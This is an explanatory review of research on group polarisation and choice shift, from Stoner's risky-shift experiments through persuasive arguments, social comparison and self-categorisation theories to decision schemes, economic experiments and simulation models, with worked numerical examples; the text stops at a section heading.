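# Computational models of group polarisation and choice shift: what simulations have added to the sociology of group decisions

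## What are choice shift and group polarisation?

Group polarisation is the tendency of a group's average opinion to move, after discussion, further in the direction its members already favoured. Choice shift is the broader term for any movement of the average, in either direction. Research on both began with Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Stoner gave hypothetical dilemmas to graduate students of management, first individually and then in groups, and found that the groups accepted more risk than their members had alone.

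In one item of this type, which psychologists call a choice dilemma, an engineer with a job for life on a modest salary is offered a job at a small new company. The new job pays more and might bring a share in the ownership, but the company could fail. Participants give the lowest chance of the company proving sound at which they would advise the engineer to move: 1 in 10, 3 in 10, 5 in 10, 7 in 10, 9 in 10, or never. Lower numbers are riskier answers, since someone who ticks 1 in 10 would advise the move even if the company had a 9 in 10 chance of failing. If five people tick 3, 3, 5, 5 and 5, an average of 4.2, and then agree on 3, the group has made what psychologists came to call a risky shift.

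Stoner's participants, all men, worked through twelve problems. Each wrote down a private judgment, and the group then talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Afterwards each man gave a second private judgment, knowing that it could differ from the group's. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999), a legal scholar's survey of the field, reports that decisions tended towards greater risk in twelve of the thirteen groups. Of the private opinions, 39% moved towards risk, 16% moved towards caution and 45% did not move. These private answers make it harder to attribute the whole effect to people going along with a decision they disliked. They also show that the effect was modest, since the average moved because more opinions shifted towards risk than towards caution, while almost half did not change.

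The finding surprised people because the common view was that a committee or board would compromise and so avoid risk. Earlier laboratory work seemed to support that view. Floyd Allport had reported in the 1920s that people made more extreme judgments alone than in groups, and Macmillan's textbook page *Group Decision Making* contrasts the new result with Muzafer Sherif's 1936 experiments, in which groups settled on middle-of-the-road judgments. Friedkin and Johnsen (2011), in *Choice Shift and Group Polarization*, a chapter of their book on social influence networks, quote an assessment that few studies in social psychology had stimulated as much research as this one thesis. More than 300 studies followed, and researchers replicated the basic result with people of various ages and occupations in a dozen countries.

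### From risky shift to group polarisation

Researchers soon found that groups do not always take more risks than individuals. Frode Nordhøy in 1962, and Stoner himself in 1968, found items on which groups became more cautious. Sunstein gives two that reliably produced this shift: whether to marry, and whether to board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. In another item, a father of two with a secure but badly paid job and no savings is deciding whether to sell his life insurance and invest the money in the stock of a little-known company. Most people advise against it before the discussion, and more firmly afterwards.

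When researchers reexamined Stoner's original data, they found that the largest risky shifts came on items where members had already leaned well towards risk, while opinions that started near the middle of the scale moved little or not at all. The starting position therefore seemed to set the direction of the shift, and perhaps its size. Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, an article on why groups fail, names the median opinion before discussion as the best predictor of the direction. It adds that American groups tended to start on the risk-seeking side and Taiwanese groups on the risk-averse side, which would make them shift in opposite directions.

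In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni studied group discussion of questions that did not involve risk. They asked French students about President de Gaulle and about American economic aid, on a scale from -3 (total disagreement) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (total agreement). The students answered, discussed the question in groups of four, and answered again. Turner and Smaldino (2020) report in *Stubborn extremism as a potential pathway to group polarization* that the mean rose from 1.36 to 1.82 on the de Gaulle item, which ten groups discussed, and from 0.88 to 1.69 on the American item, which five groups discussed. Discussion had moved opinion away from neutral, and Moscovici and Zavalloni named the general effect group polarisation.

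Accounts of this much-cited study differ on the first item. Turner and Smaldino word it as a claim that de Gaulle was too old for the task, so that a positive mean would be a criticism, whereas Brauer et al. (1995) describe the students' attitudes to de Gaulle as favourable from the start. The scores may have been reversed for that item, but either way the mean moved away from zero. The published means also pool all the participants, so readers cannot tell whether most of the groups moved a little or a few moved a lot. The American item started closer to neutral but shifted more, by 0.81 against 0.46 for the de Gaulle item, which does not fit well with the idea that bigger leanings bring bigger shifts. Lack of room at the top of the scale does not fully explain this, because the mean moved about 38% of the distance left to +3 on the American item and about 28% on the de Gaulle item. Two items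 cannot settle the matter, but they are a reason to treat the initial leaning as a looser guide to the size of a shift than to its direction.

In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop went further by sorting people according to their attitudes before they talked. They measured high-school students' racial attitudes on a scale from -9 (most prejudiced) to +9 (least prejudiced), then formed discussion groups of four to seven members with low, medium or high prejudice. After discussion, the low-prejudice groups had become less prejudiced by an average of 0.47 points, and the high-prejudice groups more prejudiced by 1.30. The gap between them therefore grew by 1.77 points, although the two kinds of group had not talked to each other. The medium groups also became more prejudiced, by 0.64 points.

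Group polarisation does not always occur. In a 1975 study by Myers and Helmut Lamm of attitudes to the role of women, groups of "feminists" shifted by 0.95 on a scale from -3 to +3, while groups of "chauvinists" showed no significant shift. A good explanation of group polarisation has to allow for groups that lean one way but do not shift.

### Three terms and a worked example

The literature uses the terms "choice shift" and "group polarisation" loosely. *Choice Shift in Opinion Network Dynamics*, a conference abstract by modellers, treats them as synonyms. Friedkin and Johnsen make a distinction between them that is worth keeping. Below, m₀ is the group's mean opinion before discussion, m₁ is the mean afterwards, and n is the neutral point, the position on the scale that favours neither side.

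The choice shift is m₁ − m₀. It can be positive, negative or zero.

Group polarisation is a choice shift with the same sign as m₀ − n, meaning that the group's mean moves further in the direction it already leaned.

Every case of group polarisation is thus a choice shift, but a shift away from the group's initial leaning is not group polarisation. This holds even if the mean crosses the neutral point and ends up further from it, as when a group moves from +0.5 to -1. A group whose mean starts exactly at neutral has no leaning, so the term does not apply to it. The medium groups in the prejudice study therefore polarised only if they began on the prejudiced side of zero.

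Bi-polarisation means that a population splits into two camps whose opinions move apart. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* makes the same distinction between a shift in a whole group's mean and "bidirectional polarization", in which two subgroups of similar size move away from each other. If two people at +2 and two at -2 move to +3 and -3, the camps are further apart, but the mean stays the same and the choice shift is zero. In everyday talk about politics, "polarisation" usually means bi-polarisation, which regularly causes confusion. Group polarisation and bi-polarisation occurred together in the prejudice study, where each set of groups polarised on its own and the student body as a whole ended up more divided.

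Suppose that four group members begin with opinions of +3, +1, +1 and 0 on a scale from -3 to +3. Their mean opinion is +1.25, so the group leans mildly in favour.

| | First member | Second member | Third member | Fourth member | Mean | Choice shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | +3 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.25 | |
| After: mean moves away from neutral | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 | +1.75 | +0.50 |
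| After: mean moves back towards neutral | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +0.75 | -0.50 |
| After: members converge, mean stays | +2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1.25 | 0 |

Only the outcome with a mean of +1.75 is group polarisation, although the members converge equally in all three cases, from a spread of three points to a spread of one. We therefore cannot infer where a group converges from how far it converges.

Even in the polarised case, nobody ended up beyond +3, where the keenest member began, and that member became more moderate. Popular accounts often get this wrong. The Macmillan page, for instance, describes the group as taking a more extreme position than any of its members held at first. That can happen, but the definition doesn't require it, and a model that can shift the group's mean may be unable to push the group beyond its most extreme member's starting position.

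### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. Researchers privately ask each participant for an opinion on a numbered scale. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups, often of four or five. Afterwards, the researchers ask each person again and compare the group's mean opinion before and after the discussion. In many studies, they first screen people so that everyone in a group starts on the same side of neutral. Turner and Smaldino point out that this keeps opponents from meeting, so the shift in these studies cannot be a reaction against people on the other side.

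Studies differ mainly in what the group has to produce. Stoner required a unanimous decision and also collected private opinions afterwards, while other researchers just let people talk without requiring a decision. Studies that require a decision often compare it, rather than the mean of the later private answers, with the starting opinions. Sunstein rightly separates the two results, because a group may adopt a position that its rules require or its most obstinate member insists on, while its members' own opinions barely change. In the studies that did collect private answers later, the shift was still there two to six weeks after the discussion, so on choice dilemmas, at least, some of the change was in people's own opinions.

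Researchers also disagree about how much of a half-point shift on a seven-point scale reflects a real change of mind and how much is a product of the scale.

### The puzzle for a modeller

In these experiments, the members' opinions typically converge, because people who talk to each other influence each other. On a typical risky item they settle around a number lower than their initial average, and on a cautious item around a higher one. Conformity alone explains why they converge but, as Sunstein notes, not why they move away from that average.

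The difficulty is sharpest in an averaging model, the oldest and simplest kind of model for the job. Each person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's present opinions, their own included, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. For the first of four members:

new x₁ = w₁₁x₁ + w₁₂x₂ + w₁₃x₃ + w₁₄x₄

Here x₁ to x₄ are the opinions, and w₁₂ is the weight that the first member gives to the second member's opinion. If the four people in the table give every opinion the same weight, a quarter, each of them arrives at (3 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.25. They now agree, and the mean is unchanged. Equal influence produces convergence without choice shift, whatever the starting opinions are.

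If everybody gives half of the weight to the member at +3 and a sixth to each of the others, all four arrive at about 1.83, and the group has polarised. If the half goes to the member at 0 instead, they arrive at about 0.83, which is a shift back towards neutral. Unequal weights are therefore enough to move the mean, but they don't explain why the favoured member should so often be on the extreme side. The averaging model also can't take these four people past +3, whatever the weights, because a weighted average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it.

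In his 1999 article *Choice Shift and Group Polarization* (a later chapter has the same title), Friedkin built a sociological explanation around this inequality of influence. Earlier explanations were based on conditions of the whole group, such as a shared norm, a decision rule or a stock of persuasive arguments.

The effect of one round of talk among four people can be calculated by hand. Discussions last longer than that, though, and influence may change as opinions change. An early paper by Friedkin and Johnsen therefore started from assumptions about how people revise their opinions, whereas previous formal work on their type of model had started by assuming that the process had already settled down. Agent-based modelling takes this further by giving each of many simulated people an opinion and a rule for changing it, letting them interact on a computer over many rounds, and tracking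 what happens to the group. The rule can be weighted averaging, an exchange of arguments, or a tendency to ignore people who are too different.

Turner and Smaldino simulated group polarisation with 25 agents who could all influence one another and held opinions between -1 and +1. They started the group at seven different average opinions from 0.2 to 0.8, and ran 100 simulations of 100 rounds for each. The model's distinctive assumption was that agents with more extreme opinions are harder to move. The groups polarised, and those with a stronger initial leaning shifted further, up to a point beyond which a stronger leaning produced a smaller shift.

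The simulation tests whether an intuitive assumption, that stubborn extremists might pull a group along with them, is enough on its own to produce the shift. It also produces a pattern that experimenters can look for, in this case the reversal among groups that are already extreme. It cannot establish that real groups work this way, since a different rule might also move the mean. Telling such rules apart requires predictions on which they disagree and data detailed enough to test those predictions. A pooled mean before and after discussion is seldom detailed enough.

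## What did psychologists think causes the shift?

In the early 1960s, Michael Wallach, Nathan Kogan and Daryl Bem attributed the risky shift to a diffusion of responsibility. They argued that people who decide together share the blame if things go wrong, so each is willing to take more risk. This was plausible while groups seemed only to become riskier, but it could not explain why groups became more cautious about selling life insurance, or why discussion moved opinions about de Gaulle, where nobody was taking a risk. Psychologists needed a cause that could push a group in either direction, depending on where it started. By the late 1970s most of them had settled on two candidates, the arguments people hear and how they compare themselves with others. A third, group identity, followed in the 1980s.

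### New arguments for the favoured side

Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein set out persuasive arguments theory in 1974. In their theory, the argument pool is the set of arguments for and against a position that could come up in discussion. Each person knows part of the pool and leans towards the side for which they know more and better arguments. When the group talks, members hear some arguments for the first time. If most of these favour the side that the group already prefers, members have more reason to prefer it, and they move further that way.

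The shift depends on which arguments are new to the group's members. Suppose four friends are advising the engineer who might leave a safe job. Each knows two arguments for leaving and one against, all equally strong, and each friend's opinion is the number of arguments for minus the number against. They all start at +1, then tell one another all the arguments they know.

| What the friends know at first | Arguments for, after talking | Arguments against, after talking | Opinion after talking |
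|---|---|---|---|
| All know the same three arguments | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Same argument against, different arguments for | 8 | 1 | +7 |
| Same arguments for, different argument against | 2 | 4 | -2 |

Groups with identical starting opinions about a move can keep those opinions, become far keener on it or turn against it. Vinokur and Burnstein expected most groups to become keener on the side they already favoured. A group usually leans towards a side because the pool of arguments favours it, and when it does, most of the arguments known to only one member will favour that side too.

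To isolate the effect of arguments, experimenters have to let people hear them without finding out where the other members stand. This is difficult because someone who gives a reason for taking a risk usually also reveals that they favour taking it. Burnstein and Vinokur, and later Verlin Hinsz and colleagues, found that people who heard relevant arguments still shifted when they did not know the others' positions.

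In *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts*, Hinsz and Davis (1984) varied the number and persuasiveness of arguments and found that both mattered. Their result supports the theory in general but conflicts with one mathematical version of it, in which a person's opinion is a weighted average of the arguments they know. Six equally strong arguments for a shift have the same average as two, so under this formula the extra four would have no effect. Vinokur and Burnstein (1978) reported that unusual arguments persuaded people more than familiar ones. This fits the theory, since an argument that everyone has already heard should add little.

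The weak point of this explanation is that nobody can observe the pool of arguments directly. Researchers can estimate it by asking people, before they talk, to list the arguments they know. If researchers instead infer from a group's shift that its unshared arguments must have favoured the side it moved towards, the explanation is circular.

### Keeping up with other people

Social comparison theory starts from Leon Festinger's 1954 proposal that people evaluate their opinions by comparing them with other people's. A culture admires boldness on some questions and prudence on others, and people like to see themselves as slightly further in the admired direction than the average person. David Myers illustrated this with a question about Helen, a writer who makes a comfortable living from cheap westerns and is thinking of attempting a serious novel. A typical person would advise her to try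 even if the chance of success were only 4 in 10, but guesses that most other people would require 5 or 6 in 10. Many of those who think they are bolder than most must be wrong. In the discussion they find out that others are as bold as they are, or bolder, and they become bolder themselves.

Psychologists have described that last step in two ways. People may have been holding back for fear of seeming odd, and being in a group frees them to express what they really prefer. Or they may be competing to regain their place ahead of the others. The outcomes can differ, because people who only want to catch up with the boldest member will stay within the group's initial range of opinions, while people who want to outdo that member can go beyond it.

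Taking away the arguments tests whether the shift depends on them. In work that Myers published in 1978, people saw others' answers to choice dilemmas but heard no reasons and had no discussion. They gave riskier answers than people who had seen no answers on the items that usually produce risky shifts, and more cautious answers on the items that usually produce cautious ones. They often went further in the same direction than the average they had seen, rather than simply conforming to it.

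People usually shift less after only learning each other's opinions than after a lively discussion. In Myers and Martin Kaplan's 1976 research on simulated juries, groups whose members stated their opinions without discussing the issue polarised less than groups that discussed it. Knowing others' opinions therefore seems to be enough to cause some polarisation, though discussion adds to it.

### Attempts to decide between the two

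Burnstein and Vinokur did not accept that these experiments had ruled out the influence of arguments. Someone who learns that several other people would take a risk may wonder why and think of reasons. In an experiment they published in 1975, participants learned how others had answered an item. Some then had time to think about that item, while others had to think about a different one. Only those who could think about the same item shifted, which suggests that learning others' positions led people to shift by prompting them to think of their own arguments.

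With Marie-France Pichevin, they also reinterpreted two findings that supporters of social comparison relied on: people choose more boldly than they expect others to, and they admire choices more extreme than their own. *What do difference between own, admired, and attributed choices have to do with group induced shifts in choice* describes two experiments with 122 female students. In the first, students' own choices were more extreme than those they attributed to others because the students were more certain about their own. The second suggested that people admire an extreme choice because it implies that the person is well informed and has good reasons for it, rather than because it is bold.

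Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron objected in 1977 that both processes are involved, with comparison giving people a motive to move and arguments making the move easier. Burnstein and Vinokur replied in *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* that persuasive arguments alone were an adequate explanation. The two sides were partly arguing about definitions. If private thoughts about why others chose differently count as arguments, psychologists can redescribe almost any effect of others' positions as an effect of arguments, and it is hard to see what evidence would count against Burnstein and Vinokur's theory.

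Social comparison and persuasive arguments theory both predict that when everyone in a group leans the same way, the group will shift further in that direction, so such groups can't distinguish the theories. For *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, Vinokur and Burnstein formed groups from two camps of similar size on opposite sides of an issue, where the predictions differ. As they understood social comparison, the camps should move further apart. Persuasive arguments theory predicts that they will move closer together, because each camp hears reasons it had not considered. In two experiments with 455 students, the camps moved strongly towards each other.

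The group's mean also polarised, as usual, but this effect was small by comparison. Members' positions can converge while their mean becomes more extreme. For example, if two people start at +3 and two at -1, their mean is +1. If the first pair moves to +2 and the second to +0.5, the gap between the pairs shrinks from 4 points to 1.5, while the mean rises to +1.25.

These results are good evidence that the camps did not repel each other. They are weaker evidence for persuasive arguments in particular, because plain averaging would also bring opposing camps together. In a more specific test, the camps converged less on popular topics, as one would expect if people had already heard most of the arguments about them. But people may also hold firmer opinions on popular topics, which alone would reduce their movement. Social comparison could also explain the convergence if the students compared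 themselves with everybody in the room and not just with their own camp.

### Conforming to an extreme prototype

Unlike the previous two theories, self-categorisation theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, depends on the people in the discussion belonging to the same group. People who see themselves as members of a group conform to its prototype, the position that seems most typical of the group and also sets it apart from outsiders. If a group of mild supporters is thinking about opponents, its prototype will be more extreme than its mean, because a strong supporter differs more clearly from an opponent than a mild supporter does. Members who conform to the prototype therefore polarise. The theory explains polarisation by conformity, which had seemed unable to explain why groups move away from their average.

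The theory implies that the same group should shift in different directions depending on which group it compares itself with. In 1990, Michael Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson predicted that a group would become more cautious when facing a riskier group, become riskier when facing a more cautious group, and converge on its own mean when it had a riskier group on one side and a more cautious group on the other. They used risky, neutral and cautious choice dilemmas, and reported that participants converged on a norm that was riskier than their starting mean on the risky items and more cautious on the cautious items.

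In a 1984 experiment, Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper separated the effect of group identity from that of information more cleanly. They played students a recorded discussion and attributed it either to a group the students were about to join or to a competing group. The recording changed students' opinions more when they thought it came from their own group, so the content of the arguments cannot be the whole explanation.

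Krizan and Baron (2006) tested whether people need to have outsiders in mind for their group to polarise. Knowing an outgroup's positions made no difference to how much groups polarised when they discussed choice dilemmas, and participants' ratings gave little sign that they thought about outgroups spontaneously. This counts heavily against self-categorisation as a general explanation, since researchers discovered the effect using choice dilemmas. It counts for less on questions of party politics or religion, where people think of the other side with little prompting. The theory may be right about when people accept influence but wrong that polarisation depends on a contrast with outsiders.

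### Isenberg's review and later work

In 1986 Daniel Isenberg reviewed 21 articles from 1974 to 1982, containing 33 separate tests of persuasive arguments or social comparison. He measured each effect as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship between the experimental treatment and the shift, and 1 means a perfect one. The average was about 0.75 for persuasive arguments and about 0.44 for social comparison. Squaring these correlations shows that persuasive arguments accounted for about 56% of the variation in shifts in the experiments that tested them, and social comparison for about 19% in its own. Isenberg concluded that both processes contribute to polarisation, that each can operate without the other, and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect.

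The review largely ended attempts to explain the shift by either process alone. But the two averages do not measure how much each process contributes to an ordinary discussion, because they depend on how strong the experimenters made each treatment. A study that gives some people excellent new arguments and others feeble ones will find a large effect of arguments, even if people rarely hear excellent new ones in real meetings.

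Later researchers asked when each process matters more. Kaplan argued in 1989 that comparison matters more on questions of value, such as how long a defendant's sentence should be, and arguments matter more on questions with a factual element, such as whether the defendant is guilty. Sieber and Ziegler (2019), in *Group Polarization Revisited*, suggested that the balance also depends on how much thought people can and want to give the issue. Weighing arguments takes effort, whereas relying on the group's average position is a shortcut. They therefore expected positions to have more influence on people who lacked either the ability or the motivation to think hard, and arguments to have more influence on people who had both.

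In their first two experiments, Sieber and Ziegler told individuals a group's average position and gave them arguments that were more or less persuasive. They varied people's ability to think about the material in one experiment and their motivation in the other, and both results fitted their expectations. A third experiment, on motivation, gave consistent results in real group discussions, so the pattern does not seem limited to people reading alone. If Sieber and Ziegler are right, Isenberg's averages partly reflect how attentive the participants in those 21 articles were.

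Some polarisation may have a simpler cause that neither theory includes, which is that people repeat their own opinions and think about them. Brauer et al. separately varied how often each group member talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeatedly expressing an opinion made it more extreme, especially in groups whose members used one another's arguments in their own reasoning. A second study confirmed the effect of sharing arguments by instructing some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Abraham Tesser and colleagues found in 1995 that just thinking about an issue for a couple of minutes can strengthen an opinion. An experimenter who attributes the whole shift to what members learned from one another will therefore overstate how much they influenced each other.

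Psychologists have not settled the matter since. *Meta-analysis*, a paper on using meta-analysis (the statistical pooling of many studies) to build theories, uses the choice between normative and informational causes of polarisation as its example of an unresolved question. According to the paper, some researchers attribute the change in attitudes to arguments, while others could not identify a cognitive change.

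### The gaps in the verbal theories

Even if psychologists had agreed on the causes, they could not have calculated how far a particular group would shift. For example, on a scale from -5 to +5, one group of four might hold opinions of +1, +1, +1 and +4, and another +2, +2, +2 and +1. Both groups have a mean of +1.75, and all their members are on the favourable side. Given suitable arguments or a suitable norm, the verbal theories predict that both groups will move upwards, but not how far or which will move further.

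According to Michael Gabbay's *Opinion Network Modeling and Experiment* (2020), this is a major problem for both the informational and the normative theory, because they predict polarisation whenever a like-minded group discusses a matter of judgement, however the members' opinions are distributed. The criticism is a little harsh on persuasive arguments theory, under which a like-minded group should not polarise if its unshared arguments favour the other side, as the four friends showed. But researchers usually know only the members' opinions, so they cannot tell which side the unshared arguments favour.

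People in groups also feel pressure to agree, and often give way to a majority. In the group at +1, +1, +1 and +4, the lone enthusiast might give in, and the mean would fall to +1, closer to neutral. In the other group, the lone moderate might give in, and the mean would rise to +2. New arguments or a shared norm could be pushing both groups upwards at the same time, and the verbal theories have no rule for combining that push with the pressure to agree. Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Rhetorically-Induced Group Polarization in Small Opinion Networks*, call this the most important open question about group polarisation. They add that psychologists had implicitly assumed that a group would converge on its initial mean if nothing polarised it, and that experiments have not borne this out. A shift alone may therefore not be evidence that something polarised the group.

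The theories also don't account for who speaks to whom. In many real groups, members talk mainly to friends or people in their own department, and in a secret organisation they may know only one or two others. A new argument might then reach some people late or not at all, and members might compare their opinions with those of two colleagues rather than ten. Gabbay and colleagues knew of only one earlier experiment that had varied the communication network, Friedkin's in 1999. It found no effect of the network, but it also found little polarisation for a network to affect.

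They point to a further difficulty: when a government is deciding how to respond to a foreign crisis, it's not obvious where the neutral point lies, so we cannot predict which way the group should shift. In their experiment on football betting, like-minded groups showed a significant risky shift on only one side of the bet, although existing theories imply it should occur on both.

Turner and Smaldino object to the theories' assumptions about individuals. Social comparison, as they describe it, assumes that people privately hold more extreme opinions than they express, and persuasive arguments theory assumes that people are moderate only because they are uncertain about the facts. Their description of persuasive arguments theory is not quite fair, since someone who knew every argument in an evenly balanced pool would also be moderate. Still, such assumptions are easy to miss in a verbal theory,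 whereas a modeller has to state them.

Some shifts may need none of the causes that psychologists proposed. A majority rule is enough to polarise the group at +2, +2, +2 and +1, because the fourth member moves to +2 without a new argument, an admired norm or an outgroup.

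## Can the rule for combining opinions produce the shift?

Majority rule is a decision scheme, a rule that turns the preferences members bring to a meeting into the group's decision. The psychologist James Davis set out a general theory of such rules in *Group decision and social interaction* (1973). He wanted to predict how often groups would reach each possible decision, given only their members' preferences and a hypothesis about how people settle their differences.

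Suppose that 60% of people would choose a risky option and 40% a cautious one, and that an experimenter randomly assigns them to groups of five. The number of members who favour risk will vary by chance from group to group. The table shows how often each split arises and how likely a group with that split is to choose the risky option under three decision schemes. Under majority rule, the larger side always wins. Under proportionality, a side's chance of winning equals its share of the members. Under equiprobability, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win.

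| Members for risk, members for caution | Share of groups | Risky choice under majority rule | Under proportionality | Under equiprobability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0 | 7.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4, 1 | 25.9% | 100% | 80% | 50% |
| 3, 2 | 34.6% | 100% | 60% | 50% |
| 2, 3 | 23.0% | 0% | 40% | 50% |
| 1, 4 | 7.7% | 0% | 20% | 50% |
| 0, 5 | 1.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All groups | 100% | 68% | 60% | 53% |

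The bottom row adds up, across the splits, each one's share of groups multiplied by its chance of a risky choice. Majority rule turns a 60% preference for the risky option among individuals into 68% among groups. If only 40% of individuals favoured it, 32% of groups would choose it. One rule can therefore produce risky shifts on some questions and cautious shifts on others, which diffusion of responsibility could not do.

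The effect grows with group size, to 75% for groups of eleven. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) compares it to a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Tails is quite likely on a single flip, but heads will almost certainly outnumber tails over 1,000 flips. The paper's political example is Bill Clinton's victory over George Bush, in which a lead of 6 percentage points among voters became 37 points in the electoral college.

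The scheme that fits best depends on the task. According to Kerr and colleagues, majority rules have the widest support and describe well how groups judge attitudes, bets and jury cases. When one answer is demonstrably right, one member who knows it may be enough to persuade the rest. If the cautious option in the table were demonstrably right, only the 7.8% of groups with no cautious member would take the risk. Equiprobability has fitted some guessing tasks, and may suit groups whose members care little about the outcome. Norbert Kerr found in 1992 that large factions lost some of their advantage as the issue became less important. If majorities cause the shift, it should therefore be smaller on trivial questions.

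### From majorities to medians

Most research on polarisation uses scales with more than two answers. A group of five facing a choice dilemma with six possible answers can start with 252 different splits, many of which have no majority. On a numerical scale, the nearest equivalent of majority rule is the median, the middle answer when members' answers are ranked. If everyone prefers answers closer to their own, the median can beat any other answer in a vote, because the median member would join everyone below in voting against a higher number and everyone above in voting against a lower one.

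Suppose five people hold positions of 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral. Their mean is 6.4 and their median is 7. If they settle on 7, an experimenter who compares this decision with the initial mean will record a shift of 0.6 away from neutral and will probably call it group polarisation. The shift occurs only because the group gave little weight to the person at 2. Tindale and Winget (2017), in *Learning While Deciding in Groups*, note that extreme members affect the median less than the mean when groups are small, as they are in most of these experiments.

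The same rule can reduce extremity, as in the earlier group at +1, +1, +1 and +4, where the median is closer to neutral than the mean. The neutral point plays no part in the rule, so the direction of the shift depends on which side of the majority the outliers are on. Polarisation will be common only if they are usually on the moderate side. This is plausible when most people are near one end of a scale, since there is more room for outliers on the other side, but it is less obvious for groups with a mild leaning.

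In 1996 Davis extended the theory to numerical judgements in a way that doesn't rely on the median. Members whose positions are close to other people's count for more. To find a member's weight, first work out how close that member is to each of the others:

closeness of i and j = e^(−θ|xᵢ − xⱼ|)

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are the two positions, e is about 2.718, and θ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. If θ is 1, two people in the same position have a closeness of 1, two people a point apart have 0.37, and two people five points apart have less than 0.01. Each member's weight is the sum of their closeness to all the others, divided by the total of these sums for the whole group, so that the weights sum to 1. The group's judgement is the weighted average of its members' positions.

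For the group at 2, 7, 7, 8 and 8, the person at 2 gets a weight of about 0.003 and each of the others about 0.25. The predicted judgement is almost 7.5, a shift of 1.1 points, compared with 0.6 under the median. Friedkin's influence weights can also be unequal, but they can belong to particular people whatever their position, whereas Davis's weights depend entirely on position.

Ohtsubo, Masuchi and Nakanishi tested Davis's model in the context of group polarisation in 2002. Gabbay and colleagues cite this study, along with Davis's and Friedkin's, against the assumption that groups converge on their initial mean when nothing polarises them.

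Neither the median nor Davis's weighted average can take a group past its most extreme member, but some groups seem to go that far. In *On a danger of deliberative democracy*, Sunstein describes research he did with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman on punitive damages, the sums juries award to punish a defendant. A jury's award is likely to exceed the median of its members' initial figures, and may equal or exceed the highest. A decision scheme for such juries would have to favour high awards over low ones, but it would not explain why high awards have that advantage.

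Arguments could also explain the shift, and in 1992 Zuber, Crott and Werner compared decision schemes with persuasive arguments theory. The two explanations are hard to separate in an ordinary discussion because the larger side usually has both more votes and more arguments. But if groups start from the same positions and know different arguments, a decision scheme that depends only on positions predicts the same spread of decisions for all of them, while persuasive arguments theory predicts that they will move apart, as the four friends did. Gabbay and colleagues list Zuber's study among the alternatives to the persuasive arguments and social comparison theories, and add that these alternatives have been tested less intensively in experiments.

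### A test with money at stake

Economists have produced the most detailed evidence on how a group's decision depends on its members' positions. In *How Individual Preferences Get Aggregated in Groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak (2013) ran seven sessions at Harvard Business School's laboratory with 172 students, 130 of whom worked in groups of five that were reshuffled twice. Before each discussion, every member secretly submitted the choice they would make for the whole group. The members then talked face to face in a private room, with no experimenter present and no prescribed voting rule. The group's decision had a 50% chance of counting for payment. Otherwise, one member's secret choice counted, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

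In one task, the group received a gift of up to 10 tokens from a stranger and decided how many to send back. The experimenters tripled every token on the way. In the other task, the group made ten choices between a safer lottery, which paid $6.00 or $4.80, and a riskier one, which paid $11.50 or $0.30. The chance of the higher prize rose from 0 to 90% over the ten choices, and the number of times a group chose the safer lottery measured its caution.

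| | Mean of individual choices | Average of group medians | Average group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens returned minus tokens received | -3.86 | -4.21 | -4.31 |
| Safe lottery choices out of ten | 6.31 | 6.44 | 6.41 |

Groups were less generous and more cautious than their average member, both by statistically significant margins, but did not differ significantly from their median member. Someone who cared only about average winnings would make five safe choices. If we take five as the neutral point, the lottery groups polarised towards caution, but the shift was only a tenth of one choice.

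Ambrus and colleagues then estimated how much the group's decision changed with the choice of the member at each position:

| Member's position in the group | Weight in gift decisions | Weight in lottery decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (least generous, or most willing to take risks) | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Second lowest | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Second highest | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Highest (most generous, or most cautious) | 0.06 | 0.21 |

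If all members counted equally, every weight would be 0.20, and if only the median member counted, that member's weight would be 1 and the others 0. The researchers rejected both hypotheses, although the evidence against equal weights was weaker for lotteries, where chance would produce differences this large about 7% of the time. In gift decisions, the middle three members had about nine-tenths of the influence. This fits Davis's idea that members whose opinions are close to others' count for more. The lottery weights fit it less well, since the most cautious member seemed to matter and the most daring one did not. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that arguments for caution may be especially persuasive.

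Even so, they attribute the cautious shift to the spread of the members' initial choices, since the member just on the riskier side of the median pulled about as hard as that member did, in the opposite direction. A few unusually daring people brought the mean below the median, so a group that settled near its median looked more cautious than its average member. The gift groups became less generous for the same reason, since a few generous people had raised the mean. Ambrus and colleagues suggest that skewed opinions could also explain why earlier experiments found risky shifts on some items and cautious shifts on others.

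They also looked for any influence on the group's decision that was independent of the members' choices, such as discussion making everybody more cautious, and found none. For lotteries this is weak evidence, because the estimate had a standard error of 0.67 safe choices, more than six times the shift they were trying to explain. The test could easily have missed an influence large enough to matter. The closeness of the group decisions to the median better supports their explanation.

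Because people worked in several groups, the researchers could also compare the effect of a member's identity with the effect of their position, meaning where their choice stood relative to the others'. In the lottery task, position explained about 36% of the variation in the distance between a member's choice and the group's, and identity explained about 20%. For gifts, the figures were 23% and 16%. These results seem to favour decision schemes over explanations based on influential individuals. But position would explain some of the variation even if all members had equal influence, because extreme members are further from almost any compromise than members in the middle.

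### Does the group have to agree?

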